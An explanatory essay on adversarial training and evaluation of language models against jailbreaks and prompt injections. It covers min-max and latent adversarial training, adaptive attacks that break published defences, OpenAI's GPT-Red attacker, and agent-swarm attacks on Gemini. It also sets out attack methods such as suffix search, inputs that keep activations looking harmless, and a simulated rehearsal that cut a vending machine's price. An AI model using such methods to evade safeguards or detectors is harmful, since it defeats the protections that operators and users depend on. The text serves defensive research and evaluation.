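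Several papers, including *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training*, write the goal of training against jailbreaks as a min-max problem with an added term for ordinary requests.

 In simplified form, it is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x')\Big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\big[-\log p_\theta(v \mid u)\big]$$

Here x is a harmful request, y is a safe answer, and B(x) contains every version of the request that the attacker may submit. In the second term, u is an ordinary request, v is a helpful answer, and λ sets the weight on helpfulness. Without this term, a model could do well by refusing everything.

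A language model usually draws its answer at random, so a small loss doesn't mean it always answers safely. A worst-case loss of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.05), or about 95%, for the safe answer y. Up to 5% of attempts could produce something else, although some of those answers may be safe too.

The inner maximisation is much harder for language models than for images. PGD can raise a pixel value by one level, but there is no halfway point between two words, and changing one word can change the answer completely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that one well-known search method uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a 20-token suffix. By comparison, the MIT group's CIFAR-10 training used 7 steps of PGD per image.

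Nobody can list everything in B(x) either, since an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. In practice, the set contains whatever the chosen search method can reach. Success is also harder to measure than in Go. Researchers often use another model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and Nasr and colleagues found that such judges can be fooled.

### Norm balls inside the network

The search can take less computation if it perturbs embeddings instead of words. An embedding is the list of numbers that a language model first converts each token into. Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb embeddings directly and report that this is orders of magnitude more efficient than searching for token sequences. Their method, CAT, combines a loss on perturbed harmful requests with a loss on ordinary data. PGD can usually find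 the perturbation quickly because embeddings vary continuously, as *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) points out.

A norm ball around an embedding doesn't correspond to a set of similar sentences. Suppose the nearest other token is a distance of 1 away and ε is 0.1. The ball then contains no other token, so the original is the only point in it that an attacker could type. An attacker can also add a sentence to the prompt, but perturbing the existing embeddings can't change the prompt's length. So even a perfect guarantee over this ball wouldn't cover any rewording of the request.

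Xhonneux and Günnemann nevertheless report experiments in which the training also improved robustness to attacks made of real tokens. The min-max objective doesn't guarantee this generalisation. The ε-ball is closer to a real threat when attackers have the model's weights and can alter embeddings themselves, but they don't have to keep their changes within ε.

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) divides the model into an early part f and a later part g, and adds δ to the activations between them. For a request x with a harmless answer c and a harmful answer r, write P for the probabilities computed from g(f(x) + δ). The two sides minimise different losses:

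$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r) - \log\big(1-P(c)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(c) - \log\big(1-P(r)\big)$$

This is a non-zero-sum game, like the one Robey and colleagues proposed for images. If the attacker raises P(r) from 0.2 to 0.4 while P(c) stays the same, the attack loss falls by 0.69 but the defence loss rises by only 0.29. A separate term, computed without perturbation, preserves the model's behaviour on harmless requests.

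The hope is that a small change to the activations can trigger the same failure as a prompt that nobody has found yet. But some points in the ball may not correspond to any prompt, and some prompts may produce activations far outside it.

Attackers can also adapt to defences that work on internal activations, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes two examples. Bailey and colleagues bypassed leading defences by searching for inputs that produce a harmful answer while the activations still look harmless. Schwinn and Geisler tested Circuit Breakers, which trains a model's internal representations to prevent harmful answers. They made three changes to the embedding attack used in the defence's original evaluation, and the modified attack succeeded every time on both released models.

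### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences for language models. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and used several kinds of automated search and a competition with over 500 human participants.

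Three of the defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, had trained the model on attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against the first two and 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, up from 2% with a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare these defences to training an image classifier on weak or precomputed perturbations, and argue that only attacks optimised during training have produced meaningful robustness.

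Their results don't fully support that distinction. Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector, had been trained with a min-max objective, but their attack still bypassed it in every case. The attack redefined the model's task in a way the detector didn't recognise. The inner search used in training had evidently missed attacks of this kind.

Other detectors were also weak, although PIGuard held the attack success rate to 71%. The defences faced different benchmarks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. So a defence that withstands one search program may still be easy for people to break.

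### Training an attacker alongside the defender

OpenAI has since optimised attacks during training on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model to find prompt injections while other models trained to resist them. The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds, and a defender earns one when it resists the attack and still completes the user's task. Training took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model.

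The perturbation set depends on what the attacker controls, not on a measure of distance. In the agent scenarios, for example, GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool's output or a limited set of files, but not the user's instructions. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these rules. These rules resemble a real threat model much more closely than a ball around an embedding does.

Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender tended to repeat one narrow type of attack, so they trained their attacker, GPT-Red, against many different defenders. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 more often than human participants had. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, found that people did better than automated search.

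OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red attacked the finished model in the competition scenarios, which were held out of training, and succeeded less than 4% of the time on average. On other held-out attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. It also resisted all the human attacks from the competition, after a person corrected one grading error.

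These are good results, but the attacker used in the test also supplied the training attacks, and the human attacks were a fixed set aimed at earlier models. The Go program that went through nine rounds of adversarial training also beat its old opponents. A new attacker trained directly against GPT-5.6 would be a better test.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks transferred from a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But when they used groups of cooperating AI agents to search for new attacks on four versions of Gemini and several models with public weights, even the most robust model remained vulnerable to the strongest attackers. Every model's resistance fell significantly as the attackers became more capable.

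Their test measured whether an injection could make a model take an unrelated, usually harmless action. A model that recognises dangerous actions might refuse a malicious version of the same attack, so the success rates don't directly measure the risk of serious harm. They also turned off Gemini's external protections. But the results show that a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that new ones will fail.

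### From one attempt to a hundred

Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 5%, this chance is about 40% after 10 attempts and 99.4% after 100. To keep it below 5% over 100 attempts, p would have to be about 0.05% or less.

Measured results can rise more slowly, because an average success rate may hide large differences between scenarios. All three groups of scenarios below have an average success rate of 5% on the first attempt:

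| Success rate per attempt | After 1 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every scenario | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 10% in half the scenarios, 0% in the rest | 5% | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| 100% in one scenario in 20, 0% in the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Differences of this kind can only lower the curve when attempts are independent, but an attacker who learns from failures can raise it. If the success rate starts at 5% and grows by 5 percentage points with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts is 97%, compared with 40% if the rate stays at 5%. Wallace and colleagues found that, for the same number of queries, an attacker that could refine its earlier attempts succeeded in more scenarios than one making independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

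Results also depend on what counts as an attempt. GPT-Red can try many versions of an attack on a copy of the defender before submitting one, and its training counts only the final version. Wallace and colleagues also let it practise on a simulation of the AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then achieved all three goals against the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. Limiting failed attempts on the real machine would not have limited this practice.

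### Updating safeguards after an attack

A company can respond to a new attack by updating its safeguards, which makes the whole service a dynamic defence even if each version of the model is fixed. This approach follows Goodfellow's advice, and its value depends on how quickly the company notices an attack. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 queries to find an exploit and can then use it successfully until the company blocks it. About 1% of all the attacker's queries succeed if the company blocks the exploit after 10 uses, compared with 91% if it takes 10,000 uses.

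*Rapid Response* (2024) tests this approach on jailbreaks. After observing a few examples of an attack, the defender generates many variations and trains a separate guard model to recognise them. This substantially reduced the success of both observed and unfamiliar types of attack, and the guard refused only modestly more harmless requests.

*RvB* (2026) tested a guard against an attacker that responded to each of the guard's updates. Over four rounds, the share of new attacks that the guard blocked rose from 0% to 45%. Later versions also blocked old attacks at least as well as earlier versions had, but 55% of the new attacks in the last round still succeeded.

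*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, gives a reason to expect this pattern. After any update to a detector, the attacker can run the same search again and keep whatever gets through. The most robust defences in its tests instead restricted where the inputs to each tool could come from. For example, a program could take an email's recipient only from the user's request, not from a web page. An injected instruction might still fool the model, but the program wouldn't send the email to the attacker's address.

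*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference when an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Filtering is easier than what the model has to do, because the program can be given the exact secrets to look for. Harmful advice has no fixed wording that a program could check for.
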